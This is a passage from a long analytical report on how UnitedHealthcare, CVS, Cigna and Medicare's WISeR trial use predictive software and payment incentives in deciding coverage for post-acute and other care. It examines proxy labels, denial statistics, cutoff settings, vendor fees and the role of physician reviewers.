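A forecasting model learns from past cases with known answers, which engineers call labels. The ideal label here would be the number of days each past patient needed daily skilled care, but facilities record the number of days each patient stayed. Length of stay is therefore a proxy label, a measurable stand-in for the quantity that matters.

"Length of stay is not some biological variable," Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ross and Herman. It also depends on whether a patient has family to help, a home without stairs and money for the bills. Some patients leave because their insurer stops paying, while payment by the day encourages longer stays. Recorded stays could therefore understate or overstate the care patients needed, depending on the patients.

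The invented patients show what happens if the insurer's cutoffs get into the data. After the first round, the recorded stays are 8, 10, 12, 13, 14 and 16 days, and four of 17 days. The mean has fallen from 16.6 to 14.1 days, although nobody's needs have changed. Suppose naviHealth trained a new model on these records and the insurer stopped paying after day 15 for ten new patients with the same needs. Five of them would leave early, by a total of 34 days, and the next mean would be 13.2 days. Each new model would look accurate because the insurer's cutoffs would make its forecasts come true.

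A standard statistical method avoids part of this problem by treating a stay that the insurer ended as incomplete, so the record means "at least 17 days" instead of "17 days". From the first round, statisticians could then work out that four patients in ten need more than 17 days, though not how many more. naviHealth has not disclosed whether it makes this correction, or whether it retrains the model on stays that it managed.

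The database probably holds many such stays. If the figures of 4 million and 6 million count the same thing, the company added about two million records between 2018 and 2023, while it was reviewing nursing care for a growing number of insurers.

The best-known demonstration of the proxy problem is *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), in which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined software that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. The hospitals wanted to find the sickest people, but the software predicted each patient's costs. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients had to be considerably sicker to get the same score. The researchers calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving the extra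 help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The software in that study could predict costs well and still choose the wrong people. Forecasts based on past nursing stays could go wrong in the same way. If poorer patients tended to go home early because they could not afford the daily charge, a model that matched new patients to them would forecast short stays for people in similar circumstances. To check whether naviHealth's forecasts do this, outsiders would need to know how the errors vary by race and income.

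### The 1 percent target

In 2022 naviHealth set care coordinators a target of keeping their patients' nursing stays within 3 percent of the length nH Predict had forecast. For 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1 percent. Ross and Herman found both figures in confidential company documents. The 2023 figure appears in an individual employee's performance goals, under the heading of ensuring "appropriate utilization".

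The target applies to a coordinator's patients as a group, so it does not require every patient to leave on time. If the forecasts for ten patients add up to 100 days, the ten can stay 101 days in total. The ten invented patients would meet the target even if each stayed exactly as long as necessary, because their necessary days add up to 166, the same as the forecasts.

But the margin is small. If one of the ten caught pneumonia and needed four more days, the total would rise to 170, which is 2.4 percent over. The coordinator would still meet the 2022 target but miss the 2023 one. To meet the 2023 limit of 167 days, someone would have to leave three days early.

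Luck alone would cause many misses. The invented stays differ from the forecast by about 6.4 days (the standard deviation), or 38 percent of the mean. Over many patients the differences partly cancel, so the typical error in the total is 38 percent divided by the square root of the number of patients. One coordinator whom Ross and Herman interviewed had 27 patients at a time, which at 16.6 days each makes about 590 stays a year and a typical error of 1.6 percent. About one coordinator in four would finish the year more than 1 percent over the forecast total, even if the forecasts had no bias and nobody stayed a day too long. naviHealth has not published the real spread, which may be narrower or wider.

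A company spokesperson said that the 1 percent figure rests on company-wide data, that it is one of several measures, and that supervisors look for reasons when it is missed. Across 100,000 stays, chance variation would almost vanish, and a 1 percent gap would be a sensible warning that either the forecasts or the stays had drifted. But the documents also apply the figure to individuals, and a presentation to staff broke the results down by employee and month. The coordinators in it met the target early in 2023 but had drifted above it by the summer, so the target did not force stays into line with the forecasts.

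Former employees still described a good deal of pressure. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth dismissed her in 2023 for late paperwork and for missing performance goals, including this one. Two others spoke anonymously, and one said that after UnitedHealth bought the company, the forecast went from a way to anticipate a stay to something "you'd better make happen or there's consequences". UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to do so. The documents are good evidence that the target existed, but the only evidence of its effect on individual patients is the accounts of a few former employees, which the company disputes.

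The 2023 target also counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. A patient who returns to hospital on day 5 of a forecast 17-day stay therefore leaves the coordinator 12 days under, which can offset another patient's overrun. The figure would improve by the same amount if the patient had recovered quickly and gone home that day.

### The company's account under oath

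Druga swore that naviHealth does not use nH Predict or its printouts to deny care, and that only physicians deny it, applying Medicare's criteria. Coordinators do use the forecast to help set the date of the next continued-stay review, when they either approve more days or refer the case to a medical director. Druga added that the coordinator makes the final decision on the schedule.

The sworn account concerns the physicians, so it is compatible with much of what the former employees described. The 1 percent target applied to coordinators, who cannot deny care but can decline to extend it and pass the case on. In court, UnitedHealth Group agreed to produce the criteria for evaluating medical directors, along with evidence that their pay does not depend on how many requests they deny. It resisted producing the measures for coordinators, arguing that coordinators do not make denials.

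The date of a review also affects who loses coverage, even if the physician never looks at the forecast. Suppose that physicians wrongly stop payment for one in four of the patients who still need care when a review takes place. At the end of day 17, four of the ten invented patients still need care, so a review then would lead to one wrongful denial on average. At the end of day 21, only two still need care, and the average falls to half a denial. A later review would also let more patients stay after they no longer need care.

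According to Ross and Herman, naviHealth told coordinators to time reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date forecast. One training document instructed them to mention the tentative discharge date at the first visit, so that a denial would not leave patients "surprised", and again 24 to 48 hours before that date. Advance warning is considerate if the patient is ready to go, but it also means that staff were preparing patients for a denial before the physician had made one.

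The sworn evidence on prior authorization is less sweeping. Druga stated that naviHealth does not currently use nH Predict for it. But from 2019 until May 2023, the nurses and therapists who screened requests ran an nH Predict printout as standard procedure whenever they referred a nursing admission to a medical director, a physician who might refuse it. The lawyers assert in their brief that medical directors "have never relied on" the software to deny these requests, and they cite Druga's paragraph about the printouts. That paragraph describes the procedure but does not address what the physicians relied on.

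One current and one former employee gave Ross and Herman a stronger account, in which staff used the algorithm to screen requests for nursing care until the summer of 2023. The two accounts nearly agree on dates but disagree on whether the forecast affected the decision or was only kept in the file.

### The Senate's figures and the question of cause

On 17 May 2023 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations opened an inquiry into UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. These are the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, and together they cover nearly 60 percent of members. The subcommittee asked for yearly figures on requests and denials from 2019 to 2022 by type of post-acute facility, figures that insurers do not have to report publicly. It also collected minutes, training materials, contracts and emails. Its majority staff, who work for the party in control of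 the Senate, reviewed more than 280,000 pages before publishing their findings in October 2024.

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all kinds of care rose only slightly, from 7.3 percent in 2019 to 7.6 percent in 2022, but its denial rate for nursing admissions rose ninefold.

| Share of requests that the insurer initially denied | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
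| UnitedHealthcare, inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| UnitedHealthcare, long-term care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana, nursing facilities | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS, nursing facilities | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's nursing denials rose from about 3,000 in 2019 to about 34,000 in 2022, while the number of requests also grew. The subcommittee found no sign that members had become healthier in a way that would explain the rise, and linked it to naviHealth. The patients' lawyers go further, citing the combined denial rate for all three types of facility, which rose from 8.7 to 22.7 percent, as evidence about nH Predict.

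The combined rate is poor evidence for that. Druga swore that naviHealth does not use the software for rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals, yet UnitedHealthcare's denials rose steeply for both. Multiplying the denial rates by the numbers of requests shows that these two settings account for about 40 percent of the additional denials between 2019 and 2022. Something other than nH Predict raised denials there, and it may also have raised them for nursing admissions.

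Several things other than a forecast could have raised denials. In spring 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee tentatively approved separate software that sorted requests into automatic approvals and cases for human review. The denial rate had risen in early tests, which the committee attributed in its minutes to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. Ross and Herman also obtained written naviHealth rules that sent whole categories of nursing request straight to a physician, including most requests for people who already lived in nursing homes or had dementia that limited their therapy. Staff said physicians usually denied these requests, but naviHealth disputed this and said the cases were complex.

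The comparison with other insurers is also inconclusive. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, and its nursing denials were slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. This suggests that hiring naviHealth does not by itself cause a sharp rise in denials, although any effect on Humana could have come before the figures begin. CVS denied nursing admissions more often than UnitedHealthcare in every year.

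The date naviHealth began post-acute work for UnitedHealthcare is uncertain. Druga put the start of "certain" post-acute work at about 1 July 2019, ten months before UnitedHealth bought the company. The subcommittee found an announcement in a March 2021 committee agenda that the Medicare Advantage division would be "moving" post-acute care to naviHealth, and counted 2022 as the first full year. These accounts can both be right if naviHealth began with part of the work and took over the rest during 2021. The word "certain" fits that reading, but neither account describes the handover.

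Neither date allows a clean before-and-after comparison. If the work began in July 2019, naviHealth was already involved for half of the year with the lowest denial rate. If it mostly began in 2021, the rate had nearly tripled before the move. The pandemic also affected the middle years, when Medicare relaxed some admission rules to free hospital beds.

The Senate's figures are strong evidence that UnitedHealthcare became much stricter about post-acute care, but weak evidence that nH Predict was the reason. The subcommittee did not claim otherwise, and called the pattern troubling whether it came from predictive technology or human discretion.

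The figures are also the wrong ones for testing the main allegation, because they count refusals of admission, while a forecast of the length of stay would mainly affect the insurer's later decision about whether to keep paying. The nearest public measure is the number of fast-track appeals against the end of rehabilitation coverage, which rose across all Medicare Advantage insurers from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022. Membership also grew, and the count excludes patients who did not appeal.

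The patients' lawyers list the day payment stopped in ten admissions, from about day 8 to about day 19, but do not list the forecasts alongside. A better test would compare the two dates for a random sample of patients. UnitedHealth Group has offered to produce records for such a sample. In the invented group, only one patient in ten recovers within a day of the forecast. If payment in the real sample stopped within a day of the forecast much more often than patients usually recover that close to it, the forecast would look like a cutoff. Physicians would still have to reread the charts to learn how many of those patients needed to stay.

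## Savings goals in model design and vendor contracts

How far nH Predict shortened nursing stays is still in dispute, but internal documents from UnitedHealthcare and CVS give clearer evidence of what the companies wanted from some of their other software. A savings goal can influence such a system through the model's objective (what its designers count as a good result), the cutoff that turns scores into decisions, or the fee the insurer pays a vendor.

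### Deciding what counts as a mistake

In spring 2021, a UnitedHealthcare committee tentatively approved an "auto authorization model" named after the company's Healthcare Economics department. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the model used several weighted factors to route requests to automatic approval or human review, including how often the company already denied the service, the service's potential for fraud or waste, and the money the company would save by automating an approval instead of paying someone to review it.

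An insurer has good reason to consider all of these, since nobody gains when nurses read thousands of requests that they always approve. But none of them measures the harm a wrongful denial does to the patient. The past denial rate can also preserve old errors. If reviewers have been too strict about a service, its high denial rate leads the model to send them more of those requests, and their refusals keep the rate high.

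In May 2021, committee members worried about the expense of "increasing manual review rates" in the Medicare Advantage division. They agreed to consider later whether to switch some rules from automatic decisions to human review. The minutes do not show the software itself denying anything, and the rise in denials during testing came from the clinicians who used it.

In October 2022, CVS estimated that automating up to 174,000 approvals of inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs, or about $76 each. It estimated the medical savings from 225,000 denials at $2.5 billion, or about $11,100 each, which made one denial worth about as much as 145 automated approvals. By these estimates, the company saves money by having a person check any request with more than a 0.7 percent chance of ending in a denial.

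Those estimates cover all of CVS's insurance business. For Medicare Advantage alone, a May 2019 presentation reported that CVS had avoided more than $660 million in medical costs at inpatient facilities in 2018, mostly from "denied admissions". Some of those denials were surely correct, and the total does not separate them from the wrongful ones. But the size of the savings helps explain why CVS gave low priority in March 2022 to a plan to require fewer prior authorizations, because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

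The same trade-off shaped a model that CVS began developing in 2019 to predict which inpatient requests its staff would approve. The developers trained it on requests from 2017 and most of 2018, then tested it on later requests at two settings. At "Maximize savings", the model automatically approved a request only if the saving in staff time would always exceed the expected cost of unwanted approvals. At "Maximize auto-approvals", it kept approving requests until the two were equal.

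| Medicare Advantage requests in the test | Maximize savings | Maximize auto-approvals |
|---|---|---|
| "Mistake" rate | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Net result for CVS | Saving of about $3.6 million | Loss of more than $400,000 |

A "mistake" here was a request the model approved but CVS staff thought the company should have denied. Across nearly half a million requests, the difference of 0.6 percentage points meant roughly 3,000 more such approvals, and CVS put the extra medical costs at more than $8 million.

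CVS thus judged correctness by its own decisions. If its denials were like those in the Inspector General's 2019 sample, about one in eight of the "mistakes" would have been approvals the patient was entitled to, and CVS would have counted them as losses. The comparison also left out any wrongful denials by the staff who handled the remaining requests.

Post-acute care looked especially risky by this measure. At the savings setting, the "mistake" rate was 5.2 percent for post-acute admissions and 0.5 percent for admissions to acute hospitals. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2 percent of Medicare Advantage requests, but only 2.0 percent of those for post-acute care. CVS first used the model in May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing facilities. It told the subcommittee that it had kept trying to automate more approvals.

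With another CVS tool, the savings target came first. On 21 April 2021 a vice president told colleagues that they had until the middle of the next week to find $19.5 million in 2022 savings for the Medicare business. One colleague wrote that the company needed the changes quickly "for their bid", apparently the price proposal that insurers submit to the government each June for the next year's plans. The idea with the largest saving was Post-Acute Analytics, a vendor's system that used AI to monitor patients in nursing facilities.

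CVS first expected the system to save $10 million to $15 million over three years. By November 2021, as it planned to expand beyond Ohio and Kentucky, it projected savings of $77.3 million. It also planned a medical review team that would be judged partly on how far nursing and rehabilitation stays fell. CVS ended the programme in 2023. The projections are good evidence of what the company wanted from the tool, but not of how much it saved or how patients fared.

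Both insurers also considered predicting appeals. In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to find post-acute cases "which may result in an appeal" and act on them earlier. The stated goal was to make the correct decision sooner, which would help patients. The subcommittee's staff suspected that the company would correct only the cases likely to be appealed. Under the payoff formula, those denials are worth the least to an insurer. Correcting them alone would raise its profit and leave other wrongful denials in place. The emails describe only a proposal. CVS made a similar model a "top priority" in 2020 but never used it.

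### Moving the cutoff

CVS's two settings were two cutoffs on one model. EviCore, a subsidiary of the insurer Cigna, reviews requests for other insurers and can also adjust its cutoff. In October 2024 the news organisations ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that EviCore's software estimates how likely each request is to be approved. The software immediately approves requests that score above the cutoff and sends the rest to nurses and doctors. Some insiders called the control over this cutoff "the dial".

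The reporters also found that EviCore promised to save insurers three dollars for every dollar they spent on its services, and that its salespeople boasted of a 15 percent increase in denials. The company replied that it uses the software to speed up approvals, that clinicians make every denial, and that its reviews steer patients towards care supported by medical evidence.

The reply and the reporting can both be true, because software that can only approve requests still affects how many reach someone who can refuse them. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, 100 at each of ten scores: 99, 97, 94, 92, 88, 84, 76, 70, 55 and 45. Each score accurately gives the percentage chance that a reviewer would approve the request. Suppose reviewers wrongly refuse 3 percent of the requests they read.

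| Score needed for automatic approval | Requests reviewed | Denials | Wrongful denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 200 | 100 | 6 |
| 80 | 400 | 154 | 12 |
| 90 | 600 | 182 | 18 |
| 95 | 800 | 196 | 24 |

Raising the cutoff from 60 to 95 nearly doubles the denials and quadruples the wrongful ones, with the same model, reviewers and patients. Most of the extra denials are correct under these assumptions, so a high cutoff is not improper in itself. But the wrongful share of the added denials is larger at higher cutoffs. Moving from 60 to 80 adds 54 denials, six of them wrongful, while moving from 90 to 95 adds only 14, also with six wrongful.

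The best cutoff for the insurer depends on the price of the care and the cost of a review. Suppose each request is for a $1,000 scan and a review costs $76, the figure implied by CVS's estimates. Moving the cutoff from 80 to 90 adds $15,200 in review costs and prevents $28,000 in spending on scans, so the insurer gains. Moving it from 90 to 95 adds another $15,200 but prevents only $14,000 in spending, so the insurer would stop at 90.

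If AI halved the cost of a review without changing any reviewer's judgement, the last step would cost $7,600 and become worthwhile for the insurer. Faster review can therefore increase wrongful denials even if it is no less accurate. The insurer would also take the last step if the price of the scan doubled.

No public evidence shows how often EviCore adjusts the dial, or for which clients. According to the subcommittee, EviCore handled more than 60 percent of CVS's prior authorization requests in a given year, and these covered specialised services. The denial rates for those services were stable from 2019 to 2022 and well below the rates for post-acute care. The stable rates give no sign that EviCore made a major change to the dial for CVS in those years, though a dial set high before 2019 would also produce stable rates.

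### Three ways to pay a vendor

An insurer that buys software or review services also has to decide how to pay the vendor. Under a licence fee, the insurer pays the same amount however many requests are denied. The vendor gains nothing directly from a denial, but the insurer still does, and the vendor may lose the contract if it cannot show savings. Promises like EviCore's three-to-one claim help to sell or renew contracts.

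A vendor can instead take on the cost of care. The insurer pays it a fixed amount for, say, all its members' scans, and the vendor pays for the scans and keeps what is left, as a plan does under capitation. ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported that EviCore had such contracts. UnitedHealthcare had more than 100 outside organisations carrying financial risk for groups of its members. The subcommittee notes that these organisations generally had to follow the insurer's policies on which services need review.

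The effect of such a contract depends on which care it covers. A medical group that pays for all of a patient's care also pays if a refusal leads to a hospital stay. A vendor that pays only for scans saves money by refusing one, while someone else pays to treat any illness the scan would have found.

Under a shared-savings payment, the vendor receives a percentage of the spending it prevents. The table compares these arrangements for a refused procedure that would have cost $4,000. It also includes a fourth arrangement, payment for the cost of the review, which is how Medicare pays the regional contractors that process its claims.

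| Contract | Vendor's gain from the refusal | If the refusal is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Licence fee | Nothing | Nothing changes |
| Payment for the cost of reviews | Nothing beyond its costs | Nothing changes |
| Vendor takes on the cost of care | $4,000 | Vendor pays for the procedure |
| Shared savings at 25 percent | $1,000 | Vendor loses the $1,000 |

A vendor that takes on the cost of care gains more from each refusal than one that receives a share of the savings. But the shared-savings vendor may have a worse incentive in one respect, because it does not have to pay if the patient becomes sicker.

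### WISeR's rules and the case for it

Since January 2026, the US government has been testing shared savings in traditional Medicare, where doctors rarely needed approval in advance, through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. The buyer is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. Private technology companies operate the trial, with one company each in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. It is due to run until the end of 2031.

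The trial covers 13 types of service in its first year, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, fusion of the neck vertebrae, treatments for fractured vertebrae, and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. In April 2026 CMS delayed two others, deep brain stimulation and a procedure to treat narrowing of the lower spine, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. The trial excludes emergency department services, and CMS says it tried to avoid services where a delay would endanger the patient.

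Doctors do not have to request approval, but if they treat the patient first, the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, and the doctors have 45 days to send the medical records. If they do ask in advance, the company should normally answer within three days, or two in urgent cases. Software may approve a request by itself, but the company must have a clinician with relevant expertise review a request before refusing it. These clinicians work for the companies, according to CMS's fact sheet for doctors. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a reviewer.

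The government gave its reasons for the model in CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025). Fee-for-service payment rewards doctors for providing more services. MedPAC estimated that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value services in 2022. Unneeded procedures also injure people, and one study that CMS cites linked treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse to as many as 6,700 premature deaths.

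Spending on skin substitutes supports some of this concern. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* found that Medicare spent $143 per person on them in Ohio, $674 in Oklahoma and $310 nationally. Both use and price varied, and it seems unlikely that patients' wounds differed by that much.

CMS also had evidence from earlier, smaller uses of prior authorization. After it began requiring approval for five hospital outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, Medicare's half-yearly spending on them fell from $51 million in late 2019 to $35 million four years later. An evaluation of prior authorization for repeated non-emergency ambulance trips found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths. Neither programme paid a vendor per denial, so this evidence supports prior authorization more strongly than it supports WISeR's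 fee.

### The fee for a refusal

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2025), in its May 2026 version, gives the rules for calculating the fee. For each refusal that stands, the company receives:

Fee = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is Medicare's average payment for the service and the care billed with it in that area, excluding the patient's share. The discount, which removes savings that Medicare's regular contractors would have made anyway, equals the share of claims they denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100 percent if the company earns at least 85 percent of the available quality points, 95 percent if it earns 60 to 84 percent, and 90 percent below that.

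With a benchmark of $4,000 and a discount of 3 percent, the fee is $970 at the highest quality score and $873 at the lowest. The company could therefore make up for the worst score by refusing about 11 percent more requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that obtained CMS's internal guide to the quality scores, criticises the reduction as too small. CMS can impose stronger penalties, by withholding payment or removing a company from the trial, but it has to find the poor decisions first.

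CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* defends the design on several grounds. Clinicians review every refusal, and CMS audits decisions for accuracy. The company receives only one payment per patient and service, however often the doctor resubmits, and must pay for processing every resubmission. It receives nothing if a resubmission succeeds within 120 days, and must return the fee if Medicare later pays the claim on appeal.

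The resubmission rule is the most useful of these to patients because a doctor can use it before treatment, but it protects them only if doctors persist. Suppose each clinician review costs the company $76, as in CVS's figures, and that the company could have approved the request automatically. A wrongful refusal then costs $76, plus another $76 if the doctor resubmits, and saves $970 if the doctor gives up. The company comes out ahead unless about 85 percent of doctors resubmit and win. That percentage would be lower if the company also had to pay for discussions with specialists, which would cost more, or risked failing an audit.

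Taking the fee back after an appeal is a weaker safeguard. A doctor cannot directly appeal the refusal of a prior request, and must first perform the procedure, bill for it and be denied, with no guarantee of payment. Few patients with back pain will risk a bill of several thousand dollars so that their doctor can appeal. When a refusal stops the procedure, no appeal can put the company's fee at risk.

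The payment conditions have other odd effects:

- A company can refuse a request because the paperwork is insufficient, and if the doctor does not resubmit it, nothing in the guide's conditions rules out a fee. The payment would be the same as for refusing a useless operation.
- A company earns nothing if it teaches doctors to stop requesting a low-value service, although CMS requires it to offer such education.
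- Doctors can earn an exemption if they submit at least 10 requests and win approval for 90 percent of them. The company then loses the chance to earn fees from their requests, so it has a financial reason to keep approvals just below that level.
- The fee depends on the average cost of the refused service. If the patient has a different treatment instead, the company still receives its percentage of the full amount.

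CMS plans to monitor part of this last problem, including increases in surgery and pain medicine prescriptions after refusals. But according to the application document, WISeR "does not hold participants accountable for the total cost of care". For that reason, CMS does not class it as a "Shared Savings" scheme, its term for schemes in which groups of doctors answer for all of a patient's costs.

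These incentives do not prove that any company has refused care to earn more. CMS pays all six companies under the same formula, so WISeR cannot show how much the fee affects denials. CMS could have learned more by paying companies in some states only for the cost of their reviews.

### The first months

Use of the targeted services fell quickly. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports findings by researchers at the school and the University of Minnesota. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the figures from their *JAMA* article. Over the first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by about 15 percent in the six states relative to other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20 percent. Use of services outside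 the trial did not change significantly, so a general fall in medical care is unlikely to explain the result.

The data came from a large collection of health records that included people not in Medicare, so the fall among the patients whom WISeR covers was probably larger. Levin-Scherz, a physician who writes about employers' health coverage, describes all the targeted services as low-value but accepts that some patients might benefit from them. The study counted the procedures that took place but did not measure how many of the missing ones met Medicare's rules.

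Delay may also explain some of the fall. According to an April survey of 16 hospitals by the Washington State Hospital Association, cited in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026), approval alone was taking four to eight weeks, whereas hospitals had previously finished the whole procedure in about two. A backlog of that length would temporarily reduce the number of procedures even if the company eventually approved every request.

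EFF sued for CMS's records in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September. Two companies had together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and Virtix had refused more than it approved. A high refusal rate does not prove error, because CMS chose these services on suspicion of waste and some refusals may reflect missing documents. But in March CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions" over whether the company was following its guidance.

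That letter was part of another release in October, which includes CMS's correspondence with four of the six companies. The table combines Hanson's account of it with the company list that WEDI (2025), an industry group for electronic health data, published before the launch.

| State | Company | Problem CMS raised |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Zyter | No decision letters sent, as of late February |
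| New Jersey | Genzeon | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days |
| Ohio | Innovaccer | Online portal not working by an extended deadline |
| Washington | Virtix | Blank or incomplete letters and unexplained denial patterns |
| Oklahoma | Humata | No letter in the release |
| Texas | Cohere | No letter in the release |

Genzeon accepted "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start-up schedule and said the faults had not affected its clinical reviews. CMS required a corrective plan from Virtix, but the law firm Parker Poe (2026) notes that the agency's findings concerned the company's speed and operations, not the accuracy of its AI.

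Innovaccer had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not fully functional or fully tested. The company said it would approve every request automatically until it could finish the work. Ohio could therefore be a useful comparison. If use of the targeted services fell there while the company was approving everything, the paperwork or doctors' expectation of refusal would explain the drop better than any software's decisions.

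Even a company that approves everything can cause harm if it is slow. In March, doctors in Ohio reported in a feedback survey that patients were in pain while they waited. One had watched three patients cry at the bedside because they had no answer about treatment for fractured vertebrae. EFF found that one request during the trial had gone unanswered for 83 days. These complaints and extreme cases cannot show how common serious harm was. Hanson similarly judges that the letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care.

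### Objections and attempts to stop the trial

Critics object to the extra paperwork as well as to the fee. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous." *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (Yaver, 2026) argues that WISeR delays critical care instead of reducing wasteful care. It also points out that CMS announced WISeR within days of celebrating a pledge by private insurers to cut back on prior authorization. The fall in use weakens the claim that WISeR does nothing about waste, since some of the forgone procedures were probably wasteful, though neither side can yet say how many.

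EFF objects that the public knows little about the software, including how the companies test it for accuracy and bias. CMS audits whether decisions match the coverage rules, but an overall accuracy score might not reveal a cutoff that sends too many valid requests to review. Publishing each company's cutoff, and the share of its refusals that auditors found to be wrong, would answer much of this objection.

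The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the notice launching WISeR was a rule that CMS had to submit to Congress. According to Hanson, GAO also found that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some Medicare claims to the companies. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to end the trial. In June a House committee had approved a bill that would ban funding for the trial, but the bill stalled. Congress instead passed a temporary spending law, which expires on 11 December 2026.

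CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services in later years. An internal planning document from June 2025, which EFF obtained, lists air ambulance transport, cancer treatment and MRI scans among the possible additions. Refusing those services could do much more harm, even if the company later reverses its decision, because the patient may not be able to wait.

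## What the human reviewer adds

Insurers answer most criticism of their software by pointing out that a physician signs every denial made on medical grounds. Many states require a physician to make these decisions, and WISeR has a similar rule. The signature protects patients if the physician reads the file and is free to disagree with the software or a colleague. But a physician can sign without opening the file, and the review that physicians do before signing varies widely between companies.

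### Who can refuse care at naviHealth

About 2,300 clinicians work for naviHealth, according to sworn declarations that UnitedHealth Group filed in February 2026. About 460 nurses and therapists screen requests for admission, and about 1,500 care coordinators follow patients who are already in a facility. Neither group can refuse care, but naviHealth also has the equivalent of about 122 full-time medical directors who can. Andrea Vogler, who oversees their training, swore that it lasts eight to twelve weeks and includes sessions on Medicare's criteria for each type of facility.

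Coordinators work directly with patients and facilities but cannot refuse payment. The physician who can refuse it reviews the patient's clinical information, according to Vogler, and so normally works from records that other people have collected.

The staffing levels also limit how long physicians can spend on each case. If 122 physicians each work eight hours a day, they have about 58,600 minutes in total. If the 2,000 nurses and therapists each referred one case a day, physicians could spend an average of about 30 minutes per case. If they each referred three, the average would fall to about 10 minutes. Neither Vogler nor Allysia Druga, the vice president who described the software, said how many cases staff refer.

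Refused nursing admissions alone would not overwhelm these physicians. UnitedHealthcare refused about 34,000 in 2022, or about 280 a year for each of today's medical directors, just over one per working day. The real caseload is larger, because the same physicians also decide continued stays, consider requests for other kinds of facility, work for other insurers and read cases they go on to approve. The numbers are compatible with careful review but do not prove it happens.

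### Before the physician opens the file

A medical director can deny only the cases that someone refers. Druga swore that staff refer a case when they cannot determine that the care is medically necessary, which leaves them some discretion. A coordinator who is unsure can approve a few more days or refer the case, and naviHealth's 1 percent target for length of stay gave coordinators a reason to refer it.

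Requiring two people to agree on a refusal protects patients, but it prevents fewer mistakes the more closely the second decision follows the first. Suppose coordinators refer 20 percent of the patients who still qualify for care, and physicians wrongly refuse 25 percent of those. The chance of a wrongful denial at each review is then 5 percent. But if physicians take the referral itself as a sign that the patient is ready to leave, they might refuse 75 percent, and the chance rises to 15 percent.

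Frequent reviews increase a patient's risk of wrongful denial. If the risk is 5 percent at each review, a patient who still qualifies at all four reviews has a 19 percent chance of at least one wrongful denial. If it is 15 percent, the chance is 48 percent. These figures hold only if errors are independent from one review to the next. They would be lower if the errors were concentrated among patients whose notes are always poor.

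The contents of the file matter as well. In April 2022, naviHealth told staff who took requests by phone not to "guide providers or give providers answers to the questions" it used in its decisions, according to instructions that the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained. This is a reasonable precaution against coaching, but a hospital employee who does not know which details matter may leave out the one that would qualify the patient.

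In January 2023, a naviHealth employee told colleagues that requests entered through the company's own portal, which used a checklist, were much less likely to need follow-up. About 15 percent of naviHealth's requests were still arriving through UnitedHealthcare's main portal, which had a different structure. The material a physician had to read could therefore depend on which portal the hospital had used. Until May 2023, the file for a nursing admission could also include an nH Predict forecast.

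An insurer can also make its physicians stricter without any software. In a December 2021 presentation to reviewers, Humana described long-term care hospitals as a "high-cost intervention" and urged the reviewers to ask doctors who recommended one "surprise questions" as a "gut check". Two years earlier, a lead medical director had called changes to the company's decision templates "important for denial purposes" because they would help Humana defend refusals on appeal.

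Humana's denial rate for these hospitals was 54 percent higher in 2022 than in 2020. The company had relaxed some requirements during the pandemic, so part of the rise may be a return to normal. The subcommittee could not establish how much Humana used predictive software to refuse requests. But the documents show that managers reminded physicians of the cost of care while training them to judge whether patients needed it.

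### PxDx and the 1.2-second denial

The insurer Cigna has a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", which it applies to bills for care that patients have already received. It works as follows:

1. A doctor bills Cigna, using one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis.
2. Software checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for that procedure. The list for vitamin D tests has more than 200 diagnoses.
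3. If the codes match, Cigna pays automatically.
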